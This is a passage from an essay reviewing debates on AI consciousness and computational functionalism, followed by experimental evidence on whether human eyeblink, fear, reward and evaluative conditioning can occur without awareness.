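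Others think the hardware matters. Seth (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. People often support such views by saying that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. A commenter in the forum discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Both points are right, but neither shows whether consciousness is more like rain or addition.

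*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) argues that a simulation could be conscious if consciousness depends on how a system's internal states affect one another, and if the computer's own states affect one another in the same way. Producing the same behaviour would not be enough. Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to say what relevant structure it lacks.

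A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself to survive, so what happens to it matters to it. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) say they think consciousness depends on this. They mention a robot that Nasuto and his colleagues controlled with rat neurons grown in a dish. The neurons were alive and received signals from the robot's surroundings, but the robot showed no sign of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue is not enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. However, the neurons also lacked the organisation of a rat's brain, so a computational functionalist would have expected the same result.

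There is better evidence that metabolism affects what neurons compute. Bishop and Nasuto describe how adenosine, a breakdown product of a molecule that cells use for energy, slowly dampens neurons' activity. A neuron's response therefore depends partly on its metabolic history. A program could include this effect, and *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) recommends using biology in roughly this way, to identify which kinds of information processing matter. Bishop and Nasuto would reply that the computer running the program still has nothing at stake. That may be true, but they haven't shown that experience requires having something at stake.

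### Does computation depend on an observer?

A more radical objection is that physical systems don't run algorithms until someone interprets them. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that computation is a description, and that only someone who already has experiences can divide continuous physical processes into meaningful symbols. If so, computation can't produce experience.

Campero and colleagues illustrate this with an electronic device that has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts. The output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are. If 5 volts stands for "true", the device computes AND, because its output is true only when both inputs are true. If 0 volts stands for "true", the same device, unchanged, computes OR, because its output is true when at least one input is.

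Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that labels such as "true" depend on an observer. But if a circuit's output changes when one input is at 5 volts and the other rises from 0 to 5, it does so whatever we call the voltages. Ma and Kanai argue that if consciousness is computational, it must depend on patterns of cause and effect like this one, which stay the same under any labels. Several parts of the system must also influence one another. A strip made of two metals that bends as it warms has a pattern of cause and effect, but it is too simple to qualify. They do not consider these requirements sufficient for consciousness.

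Bishop and Nasuto, writing in November 2026, object that the physical facts alone don't settle where a system ends or which of its states to treat as the same, so someone still has to decide. Ma and Kanai had already answered that such decisions can be mistaken. If a scientist divides up a brain in a way that predicts the wrong effects when she stimulates part of it, she has made an error, whereas calling 0 volts "true" can't be an error. This is a good reply to the charge that any description is as good as another, but it doesn't guarantee a single right description. Ma and Kanai admit that different criteria can pick out different levels of detail in the same system. There may therefore be more than one correct description of the algorithm the brain runs, and only some of these descriptions may have anything to do with consciousness.

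If Lerchner is right, no algorithm realises consciousness in anyone, so the final step of the inference fails for people as well as for machines. But Lerchner allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution. The earlier steps might therefore still be useful, because researchers who knew which procedure accompanies consciousness in people would at least know which physical processes to examine.

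Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat much of this dispute as a disagreement about which level of description matters. Their five levels start with behaviour and computation and end with an organism's relations to its environment. They applied different assumptions about the levels and the evidence to current language models and got probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They present these numbers to show how much the assumptions matter.

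### How small could a conscious system be?

Suppose model-based control turned out to be the algorithm behind consciousness. The model-based animal needed only two facts to decide about the lever, that pressing brings food and that the food is worth 0. A few lines of code could store both facts and work out the value of pressing. Hardly anyone would think this program was conscious.

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, raise this problem for many theories. If consciousness requires only that signals travel back and forth between neurons, two connected neurons are enough, and if it requires neurons to fire in synchrony, three are enough. They also describe a network of seven neurons that can settle into the stable, mutually reinforcing activity that other theories propose.

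Herzog and colleagues think that features such as attention and complexity may be necessary for consciousness, but that something has to be added to them. They doubt that a network only has to be bigger, because they see no obvious reason why ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, should be more conscious than a line of three. They also doubt that complex connections are enough, because nine neurons can satisfy one well-known measure of complexity.

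Downes (2023), in *The Brains Blog*, discusses a harsher version called "refutation by implementation", which holds that if someone can write a program that follows the core principles of a theory of consciousness, the theory must be incomplete. This goes too far because, if computational functionalism is true, the correct theory could also be written as a program, and making it precise enough to program would be an achievement. The small network argument is more careful, but it too depends on our confidence that the tiny system isn't conscious. That confidence is reasonable, but it rests on intuition rather than measurement.

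A defender of the theory could accept that tiny systems have a tiny amount of consciousness. Herzog and colleagues ask what happens when two such systems are connected. The systems might merge into one conscious system or remain two. A brain contains many small circuits, so it is unclear why we don't have many separate experiences.

Another possibility is that the short program contains only part of the right algorithm. One suggestion for exploring this, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is to start with a simple program that has a few features of human consciousness and add more until researchers struggle to name any that are missing. Theorists would have to say exactly what they think the small program lacks, but they still wouldn't know at what stage, if any, experience begins.

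Experiments on people can't settle that either, because even a participant who fails to notice a picture is otherwise conscious. These experiments may show what one procedure adds to a working brain, but not what the procedure would do on its own.

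## Does classical conditioning in humans require awareness?

To infer the algorithm behind consciousness from its function, we first need to find something people can do only when they are conscious. Classical conditioning is one of the oldest candidates. In the 1930s, the psychologist Ernest Hilgard and his colleagues found that people who noticed which of two signals mattered learned to blink at it more selectively than people who didn't notice. Since then, laboratories using almost the same procedure have reached opposite conclusions about whether people can learn such a response without contingency awareness, which means knowing what predicts what.

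### Inside an eyeblink experiment

Knuttinen, Power and colleagues (2001), in *Awareness in Classical Differential Eyeblink Conditioning in Young and Aging Humans*, tested 134 people, about half aged 20 to 35 and the rest 60 to 75. The researchers told participants the study was about how distractions affect learning and memory. Participants sat in a dim room and watched Charlie Chaplin's silent film *The Gold Rush* while wearing earphones and a headband with a nozzle that blew air at the right eye. Electrodes over the muscle around the eye recorded their blinks.

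During the film, each participant heard 60 tones and 60 bursts of white noise in a mixed order, 10 to 15 seconds apart. For half the participants, a puff of air came with every tone and never with the noise, and for the other half it was the reverse. Comparing each person's responses to the two sounds helps distinguish conditioning from jumpiness, because someone who is merely jumpy will blink at both.

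In one delay version, the sound lasted 850 milliseconds and the puff came during the last 100. In the matching trace version, the sound lasted 250 milliseconds, and 500 milliseconds of silence followed before the puff. In both, the puff came 750 milliseconds after the sound began. For two other groups, one with a silent gap and one without, it came after 1,250 milliseconds.

Knuttinen and colleagues ignored blinks in the first 100 milliseconds of a sound, since those are a reflex to the sound itself. They scored each person by how often they blinked before the puff when they heard the sound that preceded it, minus how often they blinked at the harmless sound. Someone who blinked at 60% of the sounds that preceded a puff and 10% of the harmless ones would score 50.

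Afterwards, participants answered true-or-false questions about the film and the session. Seventeen of these were about how the sounds and puffs were related, such as whether the participant believed the tone had predicted the puff. Participants who got at least 13 of the 17 right counted as aware, a score someone guessing would reach about one time in forty.

In the delay groups, the aware participants reached scores of at least 50, while the unaware ones stayed at about 10 or below. Everyone in these groups who learned to blink differently to the different sounds was also aware of the rule. In the trace groups, the aware participants finished at roughly 25 to 40, and the unaware ones never got past 10. All participants answered at least nine of the ten questions about the film correctly, so the unaware ones were awake.

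### Two memory systems

That last result was surprising because it contradicted the best-known experiment on the subject, which had used nearly the same method. In *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems*, Clark and Squire (1998) tested healthy volunteers and patients with amnesia, mostly in their sixties. The patients had damage to the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of facts and events. They acquired delay conditioning at a normal rate but did not acquire trace conditioning. Among the healthy volunteers, awareness made no difference to delay conditioning, but only those who were aware acquired trace conditioning.

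In a follow-up, *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* (1999), Clark and Squire tried to control who became aware. Two groups did a demanding second task, one during delay conditioning and the other during trace conditioning. Before trace conditioning, two more groups were told how the sounds and puffs were related, and one of these then did the second task as well. The second task disrupted trace conditioning but not delay conditioning. The explanation improved trace conditioning only in the group that didn't do the second task.

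Clark and Squire explain all this with two memory systems. Declarative memory holds facts and events that we can consciously recall, and it depends on the hippocampus and the areas around it. Nondeclarative memory includes skills and simple habits, which show up in what we do whether or not we can describe them. On this account, the cerebellum and brainstem can manage delay conditioning without help, but trace conditioning also needs the declarative system, because the learner has to build up conscious knowledge over the session that the one event follows the other. (*Fishnition* describes how some researchers have gone on to argue that honeybees must be conscious, since they manage trace conditioning too, and disputes the inference.)

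The evidence that trace conditioning needs the hippocampus is much stronger than the evidence that it needs awareness. Rabbits with hippocampal damage also fail when there is a half-second gap between the stimuli. But the hippocampus might be needed to link events across time, or to time the blink, and awareness might just accompany that. LaBar and Disterhoft similarly suggested in *Conditioning, awareness, and the hippocampus* (1998), a commentary on the experiment, that conscious knowledge could be a by-product of successful learning rather than a prerequisite for it.

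The claim that delay conditioning doesn't need awareness rests on data from few people. According to Clark's slides, *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems*, the 1998 delay experiment had seven aware volunteers, four patients and only three unaware volunteers. The groups that did the second task in 1999 had nine people each.

Clark's group later ran a simpler experiment with only one sound, a tone, and 20 people in each group. The correlation between awareness and learned blinks was −0.13 in delay conditioning, which is close to none, and 0.49 in trace conditioning. But with only 20 people, the 95% confidence interval around −0.13 runs from about −0.5 to 0.3, so a modest positive relationship in delay conditioning could easily have gone unnoticed.

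A larger study does support Clark and Squire on this point. In *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning and Awareness Revisited* (1997), Papka and colleagues tested 140 adults who were tapping, doing memory or reaction tasks, or watching a video. Those who received paired tones and air puffs learned at normal rates, and their later reports of the pairing were unrelated to how well they had learned. However, 27% of the people whose tones and puffs were never paired also reported a connection. Some of those who correctly reported a pairing were therefore probably guessing too, which would hide a relationship between awareness and learning.

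### Other laboratories get a different answer

*Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* (Lovibond, Liu and colleagues, 2011) reports two experiments that used Clark and Squire's procedure. Only the aware participants learned, in both delay and trace conditioning. Knuttinen and colleagues also trained six more older people exactly as Clark and Squire had, in case small differences in method explained the disagreement, and got the same result as before.

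Clark and Squire's group suggested that the results might differ because the two groups scored blinks differently. Clark and Squire excluded any blink that began more than 500 milliseconds before the puff, considering it probably voluntary, while Knuttinen and colleagues counted those blinks. People who know that a puff is coming may shut their eyes on purpose, so counting voluntary blinks as learned ones would make aware people look like better learners than they are. But two later experiments counted only blinks in the last 500 milliseconds before the puff and still found that learning was associated with awareness.

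One of them followed another of the group's suggestions, that telling two sounds apart might sometimes use declarative memory even in delay conditioning, so a single tone would be a purer test. But almost everyone notices what a single tone predicts. Weidemann, Best and colleagues (2013), in *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*, hid the connection between the tone and the air puff by telling 166 students that they were in a study of hearing. On each trial with a tone, a student heard a series of spoken letters at different volumes, then the tone, and had to say which letter matched the tone's volume. Fifty trials paired the tone with a puff, 25 had a puff alone, and 25 had neither.

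Even so, 114 of the students correctly answered at least four of five questions about the connection and counted as aware. They blinked more on trials with a tone than on trials without one, and this difference grew with training. The difference was significantly smaller among the 52 unaware students. The relationship between awareness and learning was no weaker in delay conditioning than in trace conditioning, contrary to Clark and Squire's account.

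The unaware students did show a small learning effect, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The effect shrank when Weidemann and colleagues counted only people with two or fewer correct answers as unaware. They concluded that the students who had produced it were probably partly aware.

A 2020 study at Auburn University, *Awareness and differential eyeblink conditioning*, tested delay conditioning in 60 students using pairs of sounds, some more alike than others. When the sounds were a tone and white noise, aware and unaware students learned equally well. With two fairly similar tones, at 1,000 and 1,400 hertz, the aware students blinked selectively near the start of the session and the unaware ones only later. When the tones were very close, at 1,000 and 1,150 hertz, nobody learned, although 15 of the 20 students in that group knew which tone came before the air puff.

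So knowing the rule doesn't guarantee learning, at least when the sounds are hard to tell apart. It is less certain that the unaware students didn't know the rule. To count as aware, a student had to answer at least 12 of 14 questions correctly and mark the timing of the puff on a diagram. A student with 11 correct answers would have counted as unaware, even though guessing rarely produces that many. Weidemann and colleagues used a lower threshold for awareness and found less unconscious learning, so the difference in thresholds may explain part of the disagreement.

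### One system or two

Lovibond and Weidemann think that a single learning system produces both the conscious knowledge and the blink. Nobody doubts that the cerebellum helps to produce the blink, and they accept that several brain regions take part. But they deny that the cerebellum and brainstem form a separate system that learns by itself, regardless of what the person knows. As evidence, they point out that abnormal hippocampal activity can interfere with delay conditioning in animals, and that brain scans show the human hippocampus becoming more active during it.

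The hardest evidence for a single-system account to explain comes from the patients with amnesia, who learned normally but could not report how the sounds and puffs were related. However, the delay experiment included only four of them. They may also have known the rule while they were learning and forgotten it before they were questioned, which is much the same objection that Block made to Velmans's evidence. Knuttinen and colleagues also mention a later experiment in which patients with moderate amnesia learned to tell two sounds apart in delay conditioning, but patients with severe amnesia did not. The patients with severe amnesia also did badly on tests of attention, so missing memories may not have caused their failure.

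An experiment devised by the psychologist Pierre Perruchet in 1985 also challenges the single-system account. He played the same tone on every trial and followed it with a puff of air on a random half of them, so runs of trials with or without puffs occurred by chance. According to *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes*, people said they expected a puff less after a run of puffs, yet they blinked more at the tone. After a run without puffs, they expected a puff more but blinked less. Their expectations followed the gambler's fallacy, since the chance of a puff was always one half.

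If a single system produced both the expectation and the blink, they should rise and fall together. The Perruchet effect seems to show that the blink follows a simple record of recent pairings while conscious expectation moves in the opposite direction. Lovibond and Weidemann reply that the extra blinking may not be learning, because an eye that has just had three puffs may be more likely to blink at anything.

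Clark's group ran a version of the experiment that bears on this reply, with 20 people in delay conditioning and 18 in trace conditioning. Both groups committed the gambler's fallacy. In delay conditioning, people blinked more when they expected a puff less, as Perruchet had found, but in trace conditioning they blinked more when they expected it more. If recent puffs just made people more likely to blink, one would expect the same pattern in both groups, because both had the same sort of runs. This is a good argument for two systems, though it needs evidence from more than 38 people.

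Perruchet's participants all had the chance to notice that puffs sometimes came with the tone, and their changing expectations suggest that they did. Their likelihood of blinking did not rise and fall with how strongly they expected a puff at that moment, but this does not show that people can learn without awareness.

### Fear without knowing what to fear

Some of the boldest claims about unconscious conditioning come from a different procedure, fear conditioning, which pairs a signal with something unpleasant, such as an electric shock or a blast of noise. Experimenters usually measure the response through the skin, which conducts electricity slightly better when a person sweats.

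Knight and colleagues (2003) played 11 people two tones, one of which came with a 100-decibel burst of white noise, and kept adjusting the tones' volume so that people heard some and missed others. When people missed a tone, they expected the noise equally after either tone, but their skin response was larger to the one that predicted it. Unlike the eyeblink experiments, this one tested awareness of the stimulus. But because participants heard the tones on some trials, they could have learned the connection then and responded to it on the others. That would show that people can express a learned fear without hearing the signal, but not that they can acquire one without hearing it.

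Schultz and Helmstetter (2010) used two striped patterns that were very hard to tell apart, one of which predicted a shock. Eight of the ten people in the difficult condition counted as unaware, yet skin responses were still larger to the shock pattern. Mertens and Engelhard (2020), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, show that the number counted as unaware depends heavily on the cut-off. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they expected a shock, and they counted as aware only if they gave the shock pattern at least 75 and the safe pattern no more than 25. Someone who answered 70 and 30 therefore counted as unaware, despite clearly having some idea which pattern predicted the shock. With a cut-off at 50, only four of the ten would have counted as unaware.

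Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt repeated the experiment in *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* (2014), and found skin-conductance learning in the 16 aware participants but not in the 18 unaware ones. They also measured the startle reflex, which gets stronger when people are afraid, and concluded that it could be conditioned without awareness. Perhaps this reflects an unconscious fear system that skin conductance doesn't detect. However, *Interoceptive fear learning to mild breathlessness as a laboratory model* (2015), which also found measures of fear disagreeing, cautions against that conclusion because one measure may simply be more sensitive than another, even if both reflect the same learning.

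People can also seem to learn from a pattern without recognising it. Experimenters usually avoid giving more than two trials of the same kind in a row, so after two safe trials the next must bring a shock. Someone who notices this, even vaguely, will sweat more before shocks than before safe trials, and the experimenter will attribute the difference to the pattern. Singh and colleagues (2013) ran the striped-pattern experiment with 31 people in the difficult condition and found that the apparent unconscious learning depended on the order of trials in this way.

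Mertens and Engelhard collected 41 studies of fear conditioning in which the experimenters had tried to hide the connection between the cue and the unpleasant stimulus. Twenty-five concluded that people can learn without being aware of the connection, and 16 that they can't. But 38 of the 41 had not controlled for the order of trials, about half had measured awareness poorly, and the typical study had only 18 unaware participants. The better studies were less likely to report unconscious learning.

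Thirty of the studies gave enough detail to combine. On average, unaware people responded more to the dangerous signal than to the safe one by 0.49 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.62), a medium-sized effect. That estimate is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones. Smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, as would be expected if small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Correcting for this bias reduced the average to 0.33.

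Mertens and Engelhard then looked at the p-values of the 20 significant results. A real effect should produce mostly p-values well below the usual threshold of 0.05. If there is no effect and researchers publish only significant results, the p-values should be spread evenly below 0.05 or cluster near it. Nine were below 0.025 and eleven above. Mertens and Engelhard concluded that there is no convincing evidence for fear conditioning without contingency awareness, which seems right given these figures.

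That does not show that conditioning without awareness never happens. If the true effect size were 0.33, a study with 18 unaware people would detect it only about a quarter of the time, so many of the failures would be weak evidence against it. Positive reports have also continued. *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* (2023) describes an unconscious fear of blurry images that people acquired within a few trials and lost quickly once the unpleasant events stopped. In *Fear learning and generalization in youth with early-stage transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms* (2025), about 63% of the young participants were aware of the connection. The unaware participants distinguished danger from safety less well, but the difference in their responses was still statistically significant. The paper does not settle whether they had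 learned implicitly or just found the rule hard to put into words.

The meta-analysis excluded eyeblink experiments, so it doesn't settle Clark and Squire's dispute with their critics. It found no evidence that unconscious learning was more common with delay conditioning than with trace conditioning, but only two of its studies compared them directly.

### Does the awareness cause the learning?

If awareness and conditioning are correlated, as most eyeblink studies outside Clark and Squire's group have found, awareness might be what allows people to learn. Conditioning might also produce awareness, since a person who notices herself blinking at a tone could work out that a puff must be coming. Or paying attention might lead to both awareness and learning, without either affecting the other. A questionnaire at the end of the session can't distinguish between these possibilities.

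Asking people during the session is better. In the 2013 experiment, students pressed a button whenever they expected a puff, and the presses were used to identify roughly when 79 of them had caught on. These students blinked at the tone much more after that point than before it. If they had caught on by noticing their own blinks, the blinking should have increased first. They did have a slight tendency to blink at the tone beforehand, but they had a similar tendency to press the button, so they had probably begun to suspect something. Clark's group also found that predictions and blinks developed together in trace conditioning. These results make it unlikely that people generally become aware by noticing their own blinks. Attention could still explain both changes, because someone who starts attending to how the tone and puff are related might learn the rule and start blinking at the tone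 at the same moment.

Giving people a second task does not separate awareness from attention either. It makes them less likely to notice the rule, but it may also stop them from attending to the tone. This weakens the conclusion from the 1999 experiment that trace conditioning failed for lack of awareness. The group that was told the rule and then did the second task is especially hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because the explanation didn't help them. They may not have been thinking of the rule when the tone came, or they may not have been paying attention to the tone.

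Weidemann, Satkunarajah and Lovibond (2016), in *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, designed an experiment to keep attention constant. They told 80 students that the study was about how well people switch between tasks. In one task, the students pressed a button when they heard a tone but not when they felt a puff of air. In the other, coloured shapes appeared one at a time, and the students pressed another button if a shape matched the previous one. To do well, they had to attend to both the shapes and the puffs.

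The experimenters then interleaved the tasks for 240 trials, so that each shape ended with either a tone or a puff. For three groups of 20 students, one shape, such as the blue star, always came with the puff. The experimenters told the informed group at the start which shape it was. They told the second group only that the tasks were related and that working out how would help. They told the third group nothing about any relationship. For a fourth group, the tasks were unrelated.

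By the end, all 20 informed students were aware of the rule, as were 16 of the 20 who were given the hint and 9 of the 20 who were told nothing. The informed group blinked selectively at the right shape from the first block of trials, and the hint group gradually learned to do so. The students who were told nothing did no better than those who had nothing to learn. The gap between the informed and uninformed groups was about 0.75 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.11).

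Because the students were randomly assigned to their instructions and all did the same tasks, the instructions must have caused the difference. The informed group knew the rule before any puff came with a shape, so their learning can't have produced their awareness. Nobody was ignoring the shapes or the puffs. This is the best evidence so far that knowing the rule affects the blink.

*I Think, Therefore Eyeblink* is weaker evidence that people can't learn without knowing the rule. That claim relies on the 15 students who remained unaware of the rule after hearing either the hint or nothing. They showed no significant learning, but the confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.41 standard deviations, so they might have learned a little. They also weren't randomly assigned to be unaware, and may have been the students who paid least attention to how the two tasks were related, as opposed to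 the shapes and puffs themselves. Weidemann and colleagues think that attention to this relationship is critical for learning.

The informed students may also have simply braced for the puff in the eye, since they knew that the blue star meant it was coming. *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* (2017) raises the possibility that awareness works by adding voluntary blinks. Weidemann and colleagues removed blinks that were early, strong and long-lasting, but they acknowledge that other researchers have questioned this method. If some deliberate blinks remained, then telling people the rule gave them a reason to blink without changing anything in the system that Clark and Squire had in mind.

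Researchers can limit deliberate blinking by leaving too little time for it. In *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning*, Etemadi, Jirenhed and Rasmussen (2023) started the air puff only 150 or 250 milliseconds after the signal, and people produced very few learned blinks even after 100 trials. Much of what looks like automatic conditioning in people may therefore depend on having time to use what they know.

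An automatic system may instead exist but learn slowly. Knuttinen and colleagues wondered whether their unaware participants would have learned with several hundred more trials, though they thought it unlikely because those participants had made so little progress. Their study used 60 pairings of sound and puff, as Weidemann and colleagues did in 2016. The Auburn students had 100, and the unaware students who heard the two fairly similar tones began to blink selectively only in the later part of the session. If unaware people could learn with enough practice, then knowing the rule would speed up this kind of learning but wouldn't be necessary for it, and a theory of what consciousness is for would have to explain the difference in speed.

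## Can people learn from rewards, or acquire likes and dislikes, without awareness?

In an eyeblink experiment, the puff of air comes whatever the participant does. Instrumental conditioning is harder because the learner has to find out which action is rewarded. To test whether people can learn this without stimulus awareness, experimenters usually hide the cue that signals when to act.

### A game with invisible symbols

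Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, had 20 people play a gambling game in a brain scanner. On each trial, an abstract symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two masking patterns. The player then had three seconds to choose whether to press a button. One choice was safe and never won or lost money. The other was risky, and it won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another, and did neither after a third. The players knew that the hidden symbol decided the result, and the experimenters encouraged them to follow their intuition.

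On average, the players won £7.50, whereas someone guessing would have broken even. By the end, they were choosing correctly 63% of the time. They improved until about halfway through, whereas Pessiglione and colleagues say that people who could see the symbols would learn in one or two trials. When the players later ranked the unmasked symbols, they preferred the winning ones to the losing ones, although nobody recognised any of them.

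To check that the symbols were invisible, the experimenters showed the players two masked symbols three seconds apart and asked whether they looked different. The players were right 48% of the time, no better than chance. The experimenters excluded two other people who beat chance on this test. Both could describe parts of the symbols and had won unusually large amounts, so even a partial view seems to help a lot.

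The check could have missed players who occasionally glimpsed a symbol, because with 120 trials a player had to be right about 59% of the time before the result differed significantly from guessing. The group average makes it unlikely that many players could see the symbols during the check, but the check came after the game, so it can't rule out glimpses during the game.

Pessiglione and colleagues also compared the players' choices with a simple model-free rule, which stores a value for taking the risk with each symbol and updates it after each risky choice, much as the model-free animal did with its lever. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to reward, followed the rule's values. If people can learn this way from symbols they never see, then model-free control is a poor candidate for the function of consciousness.

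### Other laboratories try again

Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found that people could learn to collect money using hidden cues, but only when they were attending to the place where the cue appeared. Later results have mostly been negative.

Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, first ran a more sensitive version of the masked game. In a second experiment, they shortened the delay between the cue and the outcome, in case it had been too long. They did this with continuous flash suppression, in which changing patterns shown to one eye keep a picture shown to the other eye out of awareness, so the cue could stay on while people acted and received the outcome. They also replaced money with a reward that satisfies an appetite directly.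 Both experiments found evidence that people had not learned.

Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, used the masked game again and checked visibility on every trial. After each choice, participants said whether the symbol had been symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in that answer, even a hunch. If they were right and had any confidence, the experimenters counted the symbol as seen and discarded the trial, which removed 17% of trials. The experimenters also excluded nine people who had seen more than a quarter of the symbols.

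The remaining 27 people did not learn. Their average d′ was 0.07. This is a measure of how well someone's responses distinguish two things, and it is 0 when they don't distinguish them at all. (Getting 63% right, as Pessiglione's players did, corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7.)

Skora and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which here is the probability of the results if people learned divided by their probability if people didn't. By convention, a Bayes factor above 3 is evidence of learning, one below a third is evidence against it, and anything in between is inconclusive. Theirs was 0.266, so the results were nearly four times as likely if people had learned nothing. But the calculation depends on how much learning the researchers expect. They expected a d′ of 0.7, based on the 2008 experiment, and if they had expected less than 0.6, the result would have been inconclusive.

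The experimenters also recorded heartbeats, because people might learn what a symbol is worth without managing to act on it. The heart normally slows more after a punished mistake than after a reward. When participants had seen the symbol, the interval between heartbeats was about 23 milliseconds longer after punishment than after reward, but the difference was about 1 millisecond when they hadn't seen it. This suggests that they hadn't learned the hidden symbols' values at all. However, their choices showed no clear learning even when they had seen the symbol, so it is uncertain what the heart was responding to.

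FORRT's *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the 2008 experiment, a failed one published in 2023 and also led by Skora. The failures therefore come largely, but not entirely, from one group of collaborators. Reber, Samimizad and Mormann's *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning* (2018) tested reward learning with cues at four levels of visibility, and Skora and colleagues cite its results as further evidence that people can't learn from cues they don't perceive.

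### Learning with the symbols in view, then hiding them

Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, tested whether people need awareness to learn which symbol brings a reward, but not to use that knowledge later. Each of the 38 participants did the task twice, with a different pair of symbols each time. In one version, they had 70 trials with the symbols in plain view and then 70 with the same symbols masked. In the other, the symbols were masked for all 140 trials.

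Participants pressed the spacebar to approach a symbol or pressed nothing to avoid it. Either way, the right choice won a token and the wrong one lost a token, so every trial provided information about the symbol. The experimenters used faint grey symbols and adjusted the display time for each person until that person was only guessing. This let them show the symbols for about a quarter of a second, much longer than in the 2008 study. They again discarded trials on which people had seen the symbol, and excluded 12 people who had seen it too often and one who had apparently ignored the visible symbols.

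| Stage | Average d′ | Bayes factor for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning with visible symbols | 2.90 | about 147 million |
| Masked test after visible learning | −0.26 | 0.08 |
| Learning with masked symbols | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Masked test after masked learning | −0.05 | 0.07 |

A d′ of 2.90 corresponds to approaching roughly 93% of the good symbols and 7% of the bad ones. When the experimenters masked the same symbols, performance fell to chance. Participants seem to have kept trying, since after a win they tended to repeat what they had just done, although the evidence for this tendency was strong in only one of the masked stages.

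People who had learned the symbols' values while the symbols were visible still failed to choose correctly when the symbols were masked. A theory of what consciousness does therefore has to explain why they couldn't use knowledge they already had, as well as how people acquire knowledge. Skora and colleagues suggest that choosing an action requires distant parts of the brain to work together to recognise the symbol, retrieve its value and select a response. A hidden symbol may not set off enough of this activity.

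A less interesting explanation is that the masks left too little of the symbol for the brain to recognise. Skora and colleagues reply that people have learned simple associations between stimuli hidden with similar masks. Their participants also kept glimpsing the symbols, which suggests that the display was close to the limit of visibility. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the brain could identify the symbols on trials counted as unseen.

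### Can a hidden cue trigger a habit?

Seventy trials may not be enough to make a response automatic. In *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) gave 100 people 400 training trials with four visible symbols. Each symbol led to one of two ice creams, a Solero or a Cornetto. Participants learned to take the ice cream after two symbols and pass on it after the other two. In the second half of training, they were right 99% of the time.

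The experimenters then changed which ice cream was worth having, so that the correct response stayed the same for two symbols and reversed for the other two. This resembles making an animal's food worthless and testing whether it still presses the lever. People acting from habit should do worse on the reversed symbols.

When the symbols were visible, habit affected people's choices. The 75 people in the final analysis were right 86% of the time when the old response was still correct, 67% when they had to pass on a symbol they used to take, and 54% when they had to take one they used to pass on. When the symbols were masked, they were right 46% of the time if taking was still correct and 44% if it had become correct. If passing was correct, they were right 56% of the time, whether or not the correct response had changed. Someone who ignored the symbols and passed slightly more than half the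 time would get similar scores. The Bayes factors for an effect of habit were 0.19 and 0.27.

The test with visible symbols makes it unlikely that people had forgotten what to do, a possibility the 2024 experiment did not test. Höhmann and colleagues accept that the masks might still have been too strong. They also point out that habits can run without much awareness even if the person has to be conscious of the cue. For example, someone may have to see the kettle to switch it on out of habit, but not notice that she is switching it on.

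### Letters that predict words

People can also come to like something because it keeps appearing with pleasant things, which psychologists call evaluative conditioning. Experimenters often test this with visible pictures and a distracting task, then analyze the participants who can't report which pictures went together. Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022), in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task*, revisited a multi-laboratory replication of one such experiment. Like the fear-conditioning studies, these experiments depend on a good test of who was unaware.

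Greenwald and De Houwer (2017), in *Unconscious Conditioning*, instead hid the first stimulus of each pair. A meaningless string of letters, such as DHJF, appeared for up to 75 milliseconds after a mask, and then a visible word replaced it. The words were pleasant or unpleasant in some experiments, and men's or women's names in others. One string always came before words from one category, and a different string before words from the other. Participants had to classify each word by pressing the left or right key within a 133-millisecond window centred on 400 milliseconds after the word appeared. Because they had to answer so fast, they typically got more than 15% wrong.

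After a few hundred trials, the experimenters began pairing strings and words at random without telling the participants. If people had learned the original pairings, they should now make more mistakes when a string came before the "wrong" category. They did in eight of the nine data sets in which the string lasted at least 58 milliseconds during both learning and testing. When it lasted 42 milliseconds or less during either one, there was no reliable effect. Even in the successful experiments, the effect was small. In two of them, with 97 and 85 people, d′ was about 0.12, or roughly five percentage points in accuracy.

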